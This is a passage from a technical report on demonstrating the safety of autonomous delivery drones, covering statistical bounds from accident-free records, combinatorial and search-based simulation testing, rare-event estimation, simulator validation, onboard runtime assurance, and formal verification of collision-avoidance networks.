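Counting every intervention as a failure would also be wrong. In tests of self-driving cars, a similar event, called a disengagement, occurs when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues explain that drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar situations, and sometimes miss a danger but avoid harm by luck. Drivers may also become less watchful as the car improves, so the number of disengagements can fall even if the remaining failures are just as dangerous. A company that knows regulators are watching this number has a further reason to discourage takeovers.

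Each intervention therefore needs its own investigation. A safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary, as Salako and Muhammad note, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. For a drone, the procedure could be:

1. Take the logged state of the drone and its surroundings just before the command.
2. Simulate the rest of the flight without the command, many times, with slightly different winds and sensor errors.
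3. Count a failure if the drone would have broken one of its limits.
4. When the result is unclear, count a failure for the purpose of the upper bound.

Suppose a fleet flies a million hours without an accident, but reconstruction shows that monitors prevented ten accidents. The upper bound on the accident rate is three per million hours, while the software's failure rate is about ten per million hours, with an upper bound of 17. If the company then assigns more drones to each monitor and the monitors catch only 80% of failures, the company should expect about two accidents per million hours.

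The log should also record the kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad studied software that decides whether a car's safety system should intervene, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They calculated how much failure-free operation would restore an assessor's confidence after one failure. In one example, treating both kinds of failure as the same made the answer about a thousand times too small. Under weaker assumptions about the software, no finite amount of failure-free operation would have been enough.

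Near misses are attractive evidence because they are much more common than accidents. A fleet with 200 near misses in 100,000 hours has a well-measured rate of one every 500 hours. To turn this into an accident rate, the company has to multiply it by the share of near misses that become accidents. If none of the 200 did, the rule of three bounds that share at 1.5%, and the result is:

*(200 / 100,000) × (3 / 200) = 3 / 100,000*

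This is the same bound that 100,000 accident-free hours with no near misses would have given. Near misses tighten the bound only when separate evidence, such as simulations of rare events, shows how often they turn into accidents. Near misses are still very useful for finding faults before anyone gets hurt.

### What the operators' totals support

Zipline, an American company that began delivering blood by drone in Rwanda in 2016, has one of the longest records. Its *Safety Facts* reports more than 130 million commercial miles and more than 2 million deliveries "without a serious injury". *An Operator’s Experience* (2026), which Zipline presented to aviation regulators in May, reports more than 2.3 million flights with no injuries or deaths. The company had reached 2.5 million deliveries by July, according to Popa's *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic* (2026).

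Wing and another delivery company, Flytrex, have published a much smaller record of a different kind. In January and February 2026, they made about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace near Dallas without an airspace conflict, as Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* reports. The rule of three gives these bounds:

| Record | Who counted | What did not happen | 95% upper bound |
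|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline, 2.3 million flights | Zipline | Injury or death | 1.3 per million flights |
| Zipline, 130 million miles | Zipline | Serious injury | 2.3 per 100 million miles |
| Wing and Flytrex, 8,000 deliveries | The two companies | Conflict between flights | 1 per 2,700 deliveries |

Zipline's drones had flown for a total of more than 120 years when they passed 70 million miles in 2024, according to Commercial UAV News' *Zipline makes 1,000,000 commercial autonomous drone deliveries*. At the same average speed, 130 million miles took about 1.9 million hours, so the bound is about 1.5 serious injuries per million hours. This is impressive, but slightly too weak to demonstrate the European target of one death on the ground per million hours without other evidence.

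Zipline compares its record with American driving, which averages more than 600 crashes, nearly 100 injuries and at least one death per 130 million miles. Zipline's record of no deaths proves little, because there would still be a 37% chance of none if one were expected. The injury comparison is stronger, but most people hurt in car crashes are inside the cars, and Zipline's drones carry no people.

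The comparison with 600 crashes is the weakest, because Zipline doesn't give a matching figure. If a drone can't solve a problem in the air, it comes down by parachute, and neither document gives the number of parachute landings or staff interventions. The FAA's durability tests would count many such landings as failures. Sequoia Capital's *Inside Zipline’s Autonomous System*, a page by one of Zipline's investors, advertises "zero incidents" over 140 million miles but mentions a backup flight computer that recently saved a delivery mid-flight. An engineer would want to know how often the drones need the backup.

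Whether a flight counts as accident-free depends on how an accident is defined. *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that the FAA recorded Amazon's November 2026 crash near Detroit in a preliminary accident and incident notice. Amazon said nobody was hurt, so the flight would count as accident-free in a record that tracked only injuries.

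Zipline's totals also combine flights by two very different aircraft. Platform 1 flies long distances and drops packages by parachute, while Platform 2 hovers over a customer's property and lowers the package. The company wants to make up to 130,000 deliveries a day with Platform 2 around Phoenix and Tucson, according to *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* (Walsh, 2026). Each delivery could involve three flights.

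If all 2.5 million deliveries were free of injuries and equally relevant to Arizona, they would rule out more than about one injury a week at that scale. But a timeline in Zipline's presentation, apparently of its American service, ends at 350,000 commercial flights. Even if Platform 2 made all of these flights, they would rule out only rates above about one injury a day. The real rate is probably much lower, but the flight record is too short to show this, so the evidence has to come from the design and the tests.

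In the same presentation, Zipline asks regulators to "avoid resetting approvals for every deployment". That is reasonable, since its 2.5 million deliveries are good evidence. But it would be hard to justify counting them fully towards approval of a different aircraft in desert heat and dust, which interfered with the drones' sensors at Amazon's Phoenix-area site.

The Arizona flights would soon produce their own evidence. If each delivery takes ten minutes of flying, 130,000 a day would add up to 3 million hours in less than five months. People on the ground would bear the risk during that time, so Zipline should start with a small share of those flights and expand only as far as the results so far support. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work that calculates such stages for self-driving cars.

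## Choosing test conditions and searching for failures

A delivery fleet may fly for years before one of its drones encounters a new crane at dusk, in rain, with a weak radio link. A test team can create that combination in a simulator within minutes, but the operating domain contains far more combinations than anyone could test. The team can spread its tests evenly across them or use each result to choose a next test that is more likely to produce a failure.

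### Covering combinations of conditions

If the team varies wind, light, rain, obstacle type and radio link quality, with four levels of each (calm, light, moderate and strong wind, for example), there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Sixteen tests can cover every pair of levels from different conditions, so that strong wind, for example, occurs at least once with each level of light, rain, obstacle type and link quality.

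No smaller set could do this, because wind and light alone have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs and each test includes only one of them. To build the table, the team draws a grid with a row for each wind level and a column for each light level. Each cell is one test, and its three numbers are the levels of rain, obstacle and link:

| | Light 1 | Light 2 | Light 3 | Light 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wind 1** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
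| **Wind 2** | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| **Wind 3** | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1, 3 |
| **Wind 4** | 4, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 4 | 2, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |

Each level of rain appears exactly once in every row and every column, so it is tested with every level of wind and of light. The same is true of obstacle and link. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a Latin square, and this table overlays three of them. The squares must also be chosen so that no pairing of a rain level with an obstacle level, for instance, occurs twice. Since there are 16 cells and 16 possible pairings, each pairing then occurs exactly once.

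Covering every triple takes at least 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tests. The team can achieve that minimum by running every combination of wind, light and rain once and setting the other two factors by an arithmetic rule. The reduction in tests grows with the number of factors. Twenty factors at four levels have about a trillion combinations, but a few dozen tests can cover every pair. Problems of that size rarely have a regular grid, so software usually builds the table, called a covering array, one test at a time, choosing each test to include as many pairs not yet covered as possible.

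Each of the sixteen tests contains ten triples, so together they cover only 160 of the 640 possible triples. Whether that matters depends on how many conditions have to coincide before software fails.

According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one or two conditions caused most of the software failures that its researchers studied between 1999 and 2004, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. For example, a fault might appear only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2. NIST's Rick Kuhn lists six studies in which the maximum number of conditions behind a failure ranged from four to six, but he calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". NIST concludes that testing all combinations of four to six factors is "effectively exhaustive", though it accepts that this cannot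 guarantee finding every defect.

With only five factors, the team could run all 1,024 combinations in about 51 hours on one computer, at three minutes per simulation. The small tables are more useful when there are dozens of factors or when each test is a real flight.

The NIST pattern also may not carry over to drones. The closest study in Kuhn's list, on software that keeps airliners apart, used errors that researchers had planted. Whether a drone fails can also depend on timing, such as whether a gust arrives just as it rounds a corner, and a table of wind levels leaves that out. Flights in the same conditions also vary, so a combination that causes a crash once in 100 flights will pass a single test 99% of the time. By the rule of three, the team would need about 300 failure-free runs of each test to rule out a crash rate that high, or 4,800 runs for all sixteen tests in the table.

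A company can also measure coverage by counting how many triples its existing tests include. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* treats the missing triples as the part of the input space where nobody has shown the software to be correct. This measure is particularly helpful for software that learned from examples. Programmers usually judge tests by how much of the code they run, but a neural network runs much the same code for every picture. NIST suggests that coverage of the inputs may be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate. A delivery company could count the triples in its flight logs, then simulate the ones its drones have never met.

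A score of 100% applies only to the factors listed. The table above has no row for dust, which interfered with the sensors at Amazon's Phoenix-area site, so repeating its tests a thousand times would not reveal that problem. The levels chosen for a factor can also hide faults. If the simulator always sets "moderate" wind to 12 knots, a vibration that starts at 15 knots may never appear.

Past accidents are a good source of factors that a test plan has missed. Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles*, searched six collections of drone incidents and sorted what they found into six groups: location and terrain, GPS, communication, weather and lighting, human interactions, and sensors and hardware. The five-factor table omits GPS, human error and broken hardware. The incidents included collisions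 with a goose, a hot-air balloon and a construction crane. The researchers named cranes as objects that a simulator should include, two years before two Amazon drones hit one in Tolleson.

### Searching with the robustness margin

A covering table fixes every test in advance, whereas a search learns from each result. The robustness margin of the obstacle requirement makes a convenient guide, and a simple search works like this:

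1. Simulate a flight with two walls near the route, and record the margin.
2. Move one wall slightly and simulate the flight again.
3. Keep the change if the margin shrinks, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the margin falls below zero or the computing time runs out.

Scoring each flight by its safety margin gives the search a direction, whereas a pass-or-fail score would be the same for every safe flight. The search can still get stuck at a layout where every small change makes the flight safer, even though a very different layout would cause a crash. Simulated annealing, a common remedy, sometimes accepts a layout that makes the flight safer so that the search can move on.

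Since 2024, researchers have competed to find obstacle layouts that lead drones to fly dangerously close to obstacles. *UAV Testing Competition*, a page from the software-testing conference ICST, describes the 2026 contest, which tests PX4-Avoidance, an open-source program that steers a drone around obstacles using cameras. Each entrant writes software that places box-shaped obstacles in an area of 40 by 70 metres, and a flight counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of one. Entrants can run only 100 full simulations per mission, so they have to choose carefully which layouts to simulate.

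The winning program in 2025, described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025), was based on how the drone plans its path. It placed the first wall across the route, with a third of the wall's length on one side and two-thirds on the other. The drone tends to follow the shorter part because that keeps it pointing closer to its goal. A second wall, at right angles to the first, then gets in the way as the drone turns back, which results in an S-shaped path close to both walls. A full simulation can take several minutes, so the program first tried each layout in a simplified simulator about ten times faster and ran the full version only for layouts that looked dangerous.

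Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, replaced the simplified simulator with a neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to an obstacle. They trained and checked it on 2,716 simulated flights along one straight route, about 10% of which were dangerous. For a new mission, their program shifts and rotates each layout until part of the new route lines up with the old one. The network screens thousands of random layouts, and the full simulator then checks a varied selection of those predicted to be most dangerous. Across three missions, 375 of 900 full simulations (42%) were dangerous.

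That fourfold improvement leaves out the 2,716 flights used for training. Random layouts needed about 10.2 simulations for each dangerous flight, and the new method needed 2.4. At that rate, the method must find about 350 dangerous flights before it saves as many simulations as training used, and the study had only just reached that point. The method becomes worthwhile if a team reuses the network on many missions.

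Shrinah and colleagues also recalculated the 2026 competition scores with their own program included:

| Program | Evaluated tests confirmed dangerous | Average variety of flight paths | Overall rank score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 3.4 | 5.50 |
| Shrinah and colleagues | 58 of 60 | 2.2 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 25.8 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 2.6 | 9.75 |

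The new program would have come first under the 2024 and 2025 scoring rules. It came second in 2026 because Intelligent-UAV-Gen scored higher for danger on two of the three missions. The danger score is higher for closer passes, shorter flights and fewer obstacles. The two programs' combined ranks for variety were equal. The new program's obstacle layouts were the most varied of all, but the resulting flight paths were among the most alike, so its 58 dangerous flights could be a few faults found many times over. TLQD produced barely a third as many dangerous flights, but its flight paths were about twelve times as varied, so it may well be more informative for someone assessing a drone.

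### Searching for the most likely failure

A search for the smallest margin can end in an absurd scenario, such as a light aircraft diving straight at the drone, because almost any system fails in extreme enough conditions. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The failure they looked for was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The method treats the simulator as a game for a learning program:

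1. The simulator sets up an encounter and advances it one second at a time.
2. At each step, the learning program chooses a disturbance, which in this study was what the pilots did when they had no instruction to follow.
3. The program scores the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so rare disturbances cost more than common ones.
4. If the encounter ends in a near collision, the program earns a fixed reward. Otherwise it loses points in proportion to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.
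5. The program replays the encounter thousands of times, returning to choices that scored well but also trying some that it has neglected.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. So if the reward for a failure is large enough, the most probable sequence that causes a failure has the highest total.

Suppose a drone hits a wall after either of two sequences of gusts. The first is an extreme gust, with a probability of 0.0001, followed by two ordinary gusts with a probability of 0.5 each. The second is three fairly strong gusts with a probability of 0.1 each. The first sequence has a probability of 0.000025 and a score, the natural log of that probability, of −10.6. The second has a probability of 0.001 and a score of −6.9. Adaptive stress testing would report the second sequence because it is 40 times more likely. A search for the smallest margin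 would report the first if the extreme gust drove the drone further off course.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near collisions in 18. They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft and found near collisions in 25. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters produced none in the same computing time.

In one failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond, so the pilot the software had told to climb was by then below the other aircraft. In another, three aircraft received conflicting messages because the software coordinates them in pairs, and it told all three to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew about that problem, which is some evidence that the search finds real weaknesses.

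The search found no failures in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, but it may have missed some.

A variant runs two versions of the software side by side and rewards the search when only one of them fails. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and found 28 failing sequences from 10 encounters. When they searched for cases in which only TCAS failed, they found 39 sequences from 22 encounters. A drone company could use this method before each update to look for failures unique to the new version. Any such failure would undermine the company's confidence that the new version is no worse, and the amount of old flight evidence it can keep depends on that confidence.

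### Estimating how often a failure happens

The researchers started from encounters likely to go wrong, and the learning program then made them worse, so the 18 near collisions in 100 encounters do not measure how often aircraft nearly collide in service. Similarly, Shrinah and colleagues' 42% measures how well their program finds problems, and estimating a failure rate requires a different calculation.

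The obvious method is to simulate ordinary flights at random and count the failures. If each flight fails with probability p, then N flights produce N × p failures on average. For rare, independent failures, the standard deviation of the count is about √(Np), so the relative error is:

*√(Np) / (Np) = 1 / √(Np)*

To estimate the failure rate with an error of 10%, the team has to see about 100 failures. If one flight in a million fails, that takes about 100 million simulated flights. At three minutes per flight, one computer would need about 570 years to run them.

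**Multilevel splitting** divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Before a drone hits a wall, it has to come within 30 metres of it, then 20 metres, and so on. The team simulates flights until some reach the first level, and saves the state of each flight as it does. It then starts new simulations from the saved states, with fresh random gusts, and counts how many reach the next level. Multiplying the shares of flights that reach each level, with the collision as the last, gives the probability of a collision.

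Suppose there are six stages, each with a probability of 0.1, so the collision has a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With n runs in a stage, the squared relative error of that stage's estimate is:

*(1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × n) = 9 / n*

When independent estimates are multiplied, their squared relative errors approximately add up, which gives 54/n for all six stages. For an overall error of 10%, this sum must equal 0.01, so each stage needs n = 5,400 runs. The six stages then take 32,400 runs, about 3,000 times fewer than plain simulation. At three minutes per run, one computer would need 68 days, and less in practice because most runs start partway through a flight.

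This figure holds only if the stages are independent. Many of the later runs start from the same few saved flights, so real projects need more. The levels also have to measure progress towards the failure. The drones at Pendleton were far from any obstacle when they cut their motors in mid-air, so levels based on distance to an obstacle would have been useless for finding that fault. A team would have needed a different measure, such as the error in the height reading.

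**Importance sampling** makes the dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a violent gust occurs on one flight in 10,000, and one in 100 of those flights ends in a collision. The team puts the gust into half of its simulated flights, which is 5,000 times too often, and counts each collision in a gust as 1/5,000 of a collision. After 20,000 runs, it should have seen about 100 collisions:

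*(100 / 5,000) / 20,000 = 1 / 1,000,000*

The estimate will be too low if crashes also have a cause that the team didn't think of. If drones also crash once in a million flights without a gust, the true rate is about two per million. But the 10,000 simulated flights without a gust have only a 1% chance of including such a crash. The team would almost certainly report one per million, half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%.

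*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems (2025)*, a review of the field, recommends the cross-entropy method for choosing which conditions to make more common in simulation. Testers simulate a batch of flights, pick out those that came closest to failing, shift the simulated conditions towards the conditions in those flights, and repeat. Failures found by adaptive stress testing can provide a starting point. A search can therefore help estimate the drone's failure rate, but how often the search finds failures is not itself that rate.

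### How wrong the simulator may be

All of these probabilities describe the simulator. How far they apply to the drone depends on how closely the simulated ground, sensors and wind match the real ones.

Many teams now test with a digital twin, a virtual copy of the drone and its surroundings that exchanges data with the real drone. In *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025) built a twin's terrain from American government maps and satellite pictures. Their elevation data had a point every 1 to 10 metres, so a narrow ridge could fall between two points. A neural network marked woods and buildings from the satellite pictures, but the elevation data gave only the height of the bare ground beneath them. The cables that Amazon's drones hit in Texas and Michigan would be missing from such a model.

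Errors on the drone add to those in the map. Russell Bernal and colleagues list GPS errors of 1 to 3 metres, camera mounts that give inaccurate angle readings, and delays in matching a picture to the drone's position. A drone flying at 60 miles per hour travels 2.7 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second. They recommend starting with simple missions and testing each piece of software separately before testing the whole system. Otherwise it's hard to tell whether a bad result came from the map, the sensor or the delay.

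Simulated sensors are often more accurate than real ones. If a simulator always gives the software the correct height, no number of runs will reproduce the false lidar readings at Pendleton. Simulated wind can be too smooth, particularly around buildings, where gusts change within a few metres.

To measure the error, a team can pair real flights with simulated ones:

1. Simulate the planned flight with the forecast weather, and write down the predicted margin.
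2. Fly the route while ground equipment records the wind and the drone's true position.
3. Simulate the flight again with the recorded wind.
4. Compare both predictions with the real margin.

The repeat simulation lets the team tell a poor forecast from a poor model of the drone. Indoor halls make the measurement more precise. Jiang and colleagues describe one at Harbin Institute of Technology in China, 7 metres square and 4 metres high, where 16 cameras track the drone. But a hall has no weather, so the team also needs outdoor pairs.

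Suppose that in 20 pairs the real drone came 0.4 metres closer to obstacles than the simulated one on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. If the differences follow a normal distribution, statistical tables give a multiplier of 2.4 for 95% confidence that the allowance covers 95% of flights:

*0.4 + 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.84 metres*

A simulated flight should then count as a pass only if its margin is above 1.84 metres. The log from the earlier robustness example, with a margin of +1.2 metres, would no longer pass.

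The allowance applies only to conditions like those in the 20 pairs, and predictions can get much worse elsewhere. Shrinah and colleagues' neural network had a typical error of 0.50 metres on the route it had trained for, but 0.71, 1.35 and 1.46 metres on the three competition missions. The largest error is almost as big as the 1.5-metre limit that the network was supposed to help enforce. The researchers say the error grew because the other missions cross the obstacle area up to three times, while the training route crosses it once. Selection probably contributed too, because a program that picks the layouts with the lowest predictions will tend to pick those for which the prediction was too low. That would help to explain why the error rose even on the mission that crosses the area only once.

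Estimates of rare failure rates are much more sensitive to errors in the simulated conditions than estimates of common ones. Suppose a drone crashes only in gusts more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average, which a normal distribution produces about once in a million flights. If the standard deviation of real gusts is 10% larger than in the simulation, the true rate is about eight per million. If it is 20% larger, the rate is about 37 per million. Running 100 million simulations to reduce the sampling error to 10% would be misplaced effort, because a small error in the wind model distorts the estimate far more.

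Paired flights can't settle the question at that level, because even if the simulator is never badly wrong in 20 pairs, the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad errors is still 14% of flights. A safety case should therefore give a simulated failure rate as a range and state the assumptions behind it. In this example, the range might be 1 to 37 crashes per million flights, assuming gusts vary up to 20% more than in the model.

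### Choosing the real flights

The history of ACAS X illustrates what flight tests are for. Lee and colleagues cite a comparison of ACAS X with TCAS that used 75 million simulated encounters. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that the team flew 279 encounters in two major series of flight tests during development. The test aircraft had to stay safely apart throughout, so those flights could not show how often the software fails. The team used them to check and correct the simulator, hear what pilots thought of the alerts and find faults to fix. Pilots then flew with the system for nine months of ordinary operations, which revealed more changes it needed.

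A drone company should likewise choose flights that are likely to expose errors in the simulator. For the pharmacy deliveries over one suburb, a first programme of 60 flights might look like this:

| Flights | How the team chooses them | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | From the table that covers every pair of conditions | Whether an ordinary combination causes trouble |
| 20 | Five from each of four different kinds of simulated failure, with the obstacles moved back to a safe distance | Whether the simulator predicts close passes correctly |
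| 12 | The same flight, repeated | How much flights vary when nothing changes |
| 12 | At random from the planned routes and times | Whether the simulator is wrong where nobody suspected it |

The 20 flights should cover different kinds of failure, because five versions of the same S-shaped path would test the same part of the simulator. Among similar failures, the team should prefer the most probable one and the one whose result changes most when the team adjusts an uncertain setting, such as gust strength. The random flights can reveal errors in flights that the simulator predicts will be safe, which a search for failures never selects.

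Testers need to work up to close passes gradually. The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook (2025)*, a set of repeatable tests for small drones in cities, includes flights through passages 3, 2 and 1 metres wide. In these tests, a trial fails if the drone crashes and can't resume flying without human help. A delivery company could start with the widest passage, compare the result with the simulator's prediction and move to a narrower one only if the two agree to within the allowance. Soft obstacles would limit the damage from a collision. The team can weaken the radio link at any time, but it may have to wait weeks for a day with both strong wind and heavy rain.

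If a real flight differs from the simulation, the team should correct the simulator and run the searches again, because the old list of failures may no longer be right. The developers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternating between simulated evaluations and changes to the software. But a team that adjusts a simulator until it matches all 60 flights has no flights left to check it with. The company should therefore withhold the results of the 12 random flights from the people adjusting the simulator until they have finished.

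## Limits enforced on board and properties that can be proved

Even with well-chosen tests, a drone will sometimes meet a combination of conditions that nobody tried. Runtime assurance makes those cases less dangerous. Complex software still flies the drone, but a small onboard program checks each action the drone is about to take and switches to a simple fallback if that action would break a limit. This program is usually called a safety monitor, but this report calls it a "checker" to avoid confusion with the person watching the screen. To show that the drone will stay within that limit, engineers then need strong evidence mainly about the checker and the fallback.

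### A virtual fence, step by step

A virtual fence is a boundary on a map that the drone must not cross. Several times a second, the following happens on board:

1. The complex software proposes an action, such as flying on towards an address at 20 metres per second.
2. The checker takes the drone's position and speed and predicts where the drone would stop if the fallback took over at the next check.
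3. If that point is inside the fence, the proposed action goes ahead.
4. If it isn't, a switch cuts off the complex software and the fallback brakes the drone to a hover.
5. The complex software gets control back once it proposes an action that keeps the drone safely inside.

The stopping distance has two parts. During the delay t before braking starts, a drone at speed v covers v × t. Braking at a deceleration of a then takes another v²/2a:

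*stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)*

At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the drone needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop, so the switch must come at least 50 metres from the fence. The distance rises to 60 metres if wind or a heavy package reduces the braking to 4 m/s², or if the delay doubles to one second with the original braking. At 26.8 m/s (60 miles per hour), with the original delay and braking, the drone needs 85 metres. Any possible error in the position estimate must be added to these distances. The designer therefore has to use the worst braking, delay and position error that the operating domain allows.

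Some fences alert a person instead. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a program in the ground station that estimates how soon a drone will cross the boundary and informs the remote pilot. In the illustrative time budget for a remote monitor, the drone began to respond after nine seconds. At 20 m/s it would travel 180 metres in that time, so the alert would have to come 220 metres from the fence instead of 50.

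A drone that brakes hard can fly much closer to a virtual fence. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, had a pilot try to fly a racing drone through one at 104 km/h. The software began to brake 15 metres from the fence and stopped the drone 1.7 metres short of it. That implies a deceleration of about 31 m/s², six times the figure above. The drone tilted almost 90 degrees to brake this hard, which a delivery drone with a package probably couldn't do.

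Runtime assurance can also make a demanding target much easier to demonstrate. Suppose the complex software heads for the fence once in 1,000 flight hours and the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses. The drone then crosses the fence about once in a million hours. By the rule of three, the company can support the first figure with about 3,000 flight hours in which the software never heads for the fence, and the second with about 3,000 uses of the fallback without a failure. Demonstrating the combined rate directly would take about 3 million flight hours without a crossing. The shortcut works only if the two failures are independent.

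### The standard for such designs

The main standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21. It replaced a 2017 version, and ASTM lists it as active. It requires the checker, the switch, one or more fallbacks, and an input manager, which tests sensor data for errors before the other parts use it.

The standard defines an outer limit that the drone must never cross and an inner limit at which the fallback takes over. In the example, they are 50 metres apart. A drone between them is still safe, but if it crosses the outer limit, the runtime assurance has failed. The designer has to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The standard also recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing rapid switching between the complex software and the fallback.

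The protection extends only to conditions that both the checker and a fallback can handle. If engineers have verified the checker in winds of up to 30 knots but the braking fallback only up to 20, the protection holds only up to 20 knots. Runtime assurance therefore has its own operating domain, and the standard allows designers to rely on it only within that domain.

Companies have a strong commercial reason to adopt this design, because they don't have to restart the count of accident-free hours after every software update. Under the standard, a company can update the complex software with few changes to its approval, because the evidence for the checker and the fallback still applies. But the standard warns against using runtime assurance to make up for poor complex software. If an update makes the drone head for the fence ten times as often, and the fallback fails at the same rate as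 before, the drone will cross the fence ten times as often.

The unverified part can be a person rather than software. The standard's example is the system that stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, where the unverified part is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

### Flight tests at NASA

*SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a NASA virtual fence that works separately from the drone's autopilot. It surrounds each no-fly zone with two lines, which lie farther from the zone the faster the drone flies. At the first line, the system warns the autopilot, which can then turn the drone away. The second line is for a drone that no longer responds to commands, and is far enough out that the drone would hit the ground before reaching the zone if the system cut its power. A drone falling from 30 metres at 8 m/s would travel about 20 metres horizontally, ignoring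 air resistance.

In one test, a drone flew at 8 m/s towards a no-fly zone above a road junction. It turned back at the warning line, then approached twice more, getting closer each time because it was flying more slowly. In another test, the autopilot did not act on the warning, and the system landed the drone before it reached the zone. Repeated flights across a simple boundary produced no false alarms or missed crossings.

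Ancel, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, built this fence into a wider system on a drone with eight rotors. These were its other checks:

| Hazard | Trigger | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Poor position data | Satellite count down to 6, or position uncertainty up to 10 metres | Land immediately |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
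| Lost radio link | No valid signal from the pilot's controller | Fly to an assigned landing place |
| Nearby obstacle | Less than 50 feet (15 metres) away | Hover |
| Danger to people below | A combination of the chance of losing control and the likely casualties | Land immediately or fly to an assigned landing place |

If several alarms coincided, an immediate landing took priority over flying to an assigned landing place, and hovering came last. In the first 61 flights, the system only logged what it would have done. In the next 54, which ended in October 2023, it commanded the autopilot. During one of these flights it intervened four times, commanding two hovers, one flight towards an assigned landing place and one immediate landing. The pilot took back control each time. The autopilot responded almost at once in nearly all cases.

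The buildings and crowds existed only in the software, and the tests did not cover how well the autopilot flew after changing mode. Even if every intervention in the 54 flights had worked, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one flight in 18, by the rule of three.

The fixed 50-foot (15-metre) threshold is also too short for a fast drone. With the delay and braking from the fence example, a drone can stop within that distance from about 10 m/s, but not from 20 m/s.

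### Proving that the switch works

Tests can sample only some approaches to the fence, whereas a proof can cover all of them. For the fence, the argument runs like this:

1. At take-off, the drone is able to stop inside the fence.
2. At each check, the complex software keeps control only if the drone will still be able to stop inside the fence at the next check, whatever the software does in between.
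3. Otherwise the fallback brakes, and the drone stops inside the fence.

The drone can therefore always stop in time, so it never crosses the fence. Mathematicians call a condition that stays true in this way an invariant. The argument does not depend on how the complex software makes its decisions, so it holds even for a neural network that nobody understands.

Young and colleagues verified their boundary algorithms with PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The verification revealed awkward boundary shapes that the algorithms had to handle. But the proof for the fence assumes that the drone brakes at 5 m/s² or more, responds within half a second and has a correct position. If any of these assumptions is false, the drone can cross the fence even though the proof is correct.

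Tests on a crewed fighter jet in September 2024 show how this can happen. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system installed on the X-62, a modified F-16. The system blended the pilot's commands with those of the fallback, giving the fallback more weight as the aircraft approached a limit, rather than switching abruptly. In 14 tests over five flights, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on position, altitude and g-force. The aircraft stayed inside the fence and the altitude limits.

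The g-force limit was 4 g. In the team's simplified model, the aircraft's g-force never exceeds the commanded value, so capping the command at 4 g guarantees that the aircraft stays within the limit. The real aircraft exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. A slightly lower cap would have allowed for this. The model also leaves out wind, which matters much more for a small drone than for an F-16.

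### Proving properties of a neural network

Engineers can also prove some things about the complex software itself. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Its designers experimented with replacing a very large table of advice with 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers as input, which are the other aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed, and the drone's own speed. It outputs either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One desirable property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone.

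In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of this kind with a program called Reluplex. Each network they checked had 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Earlier methods had worked only on networks up to about a tenth of that size.

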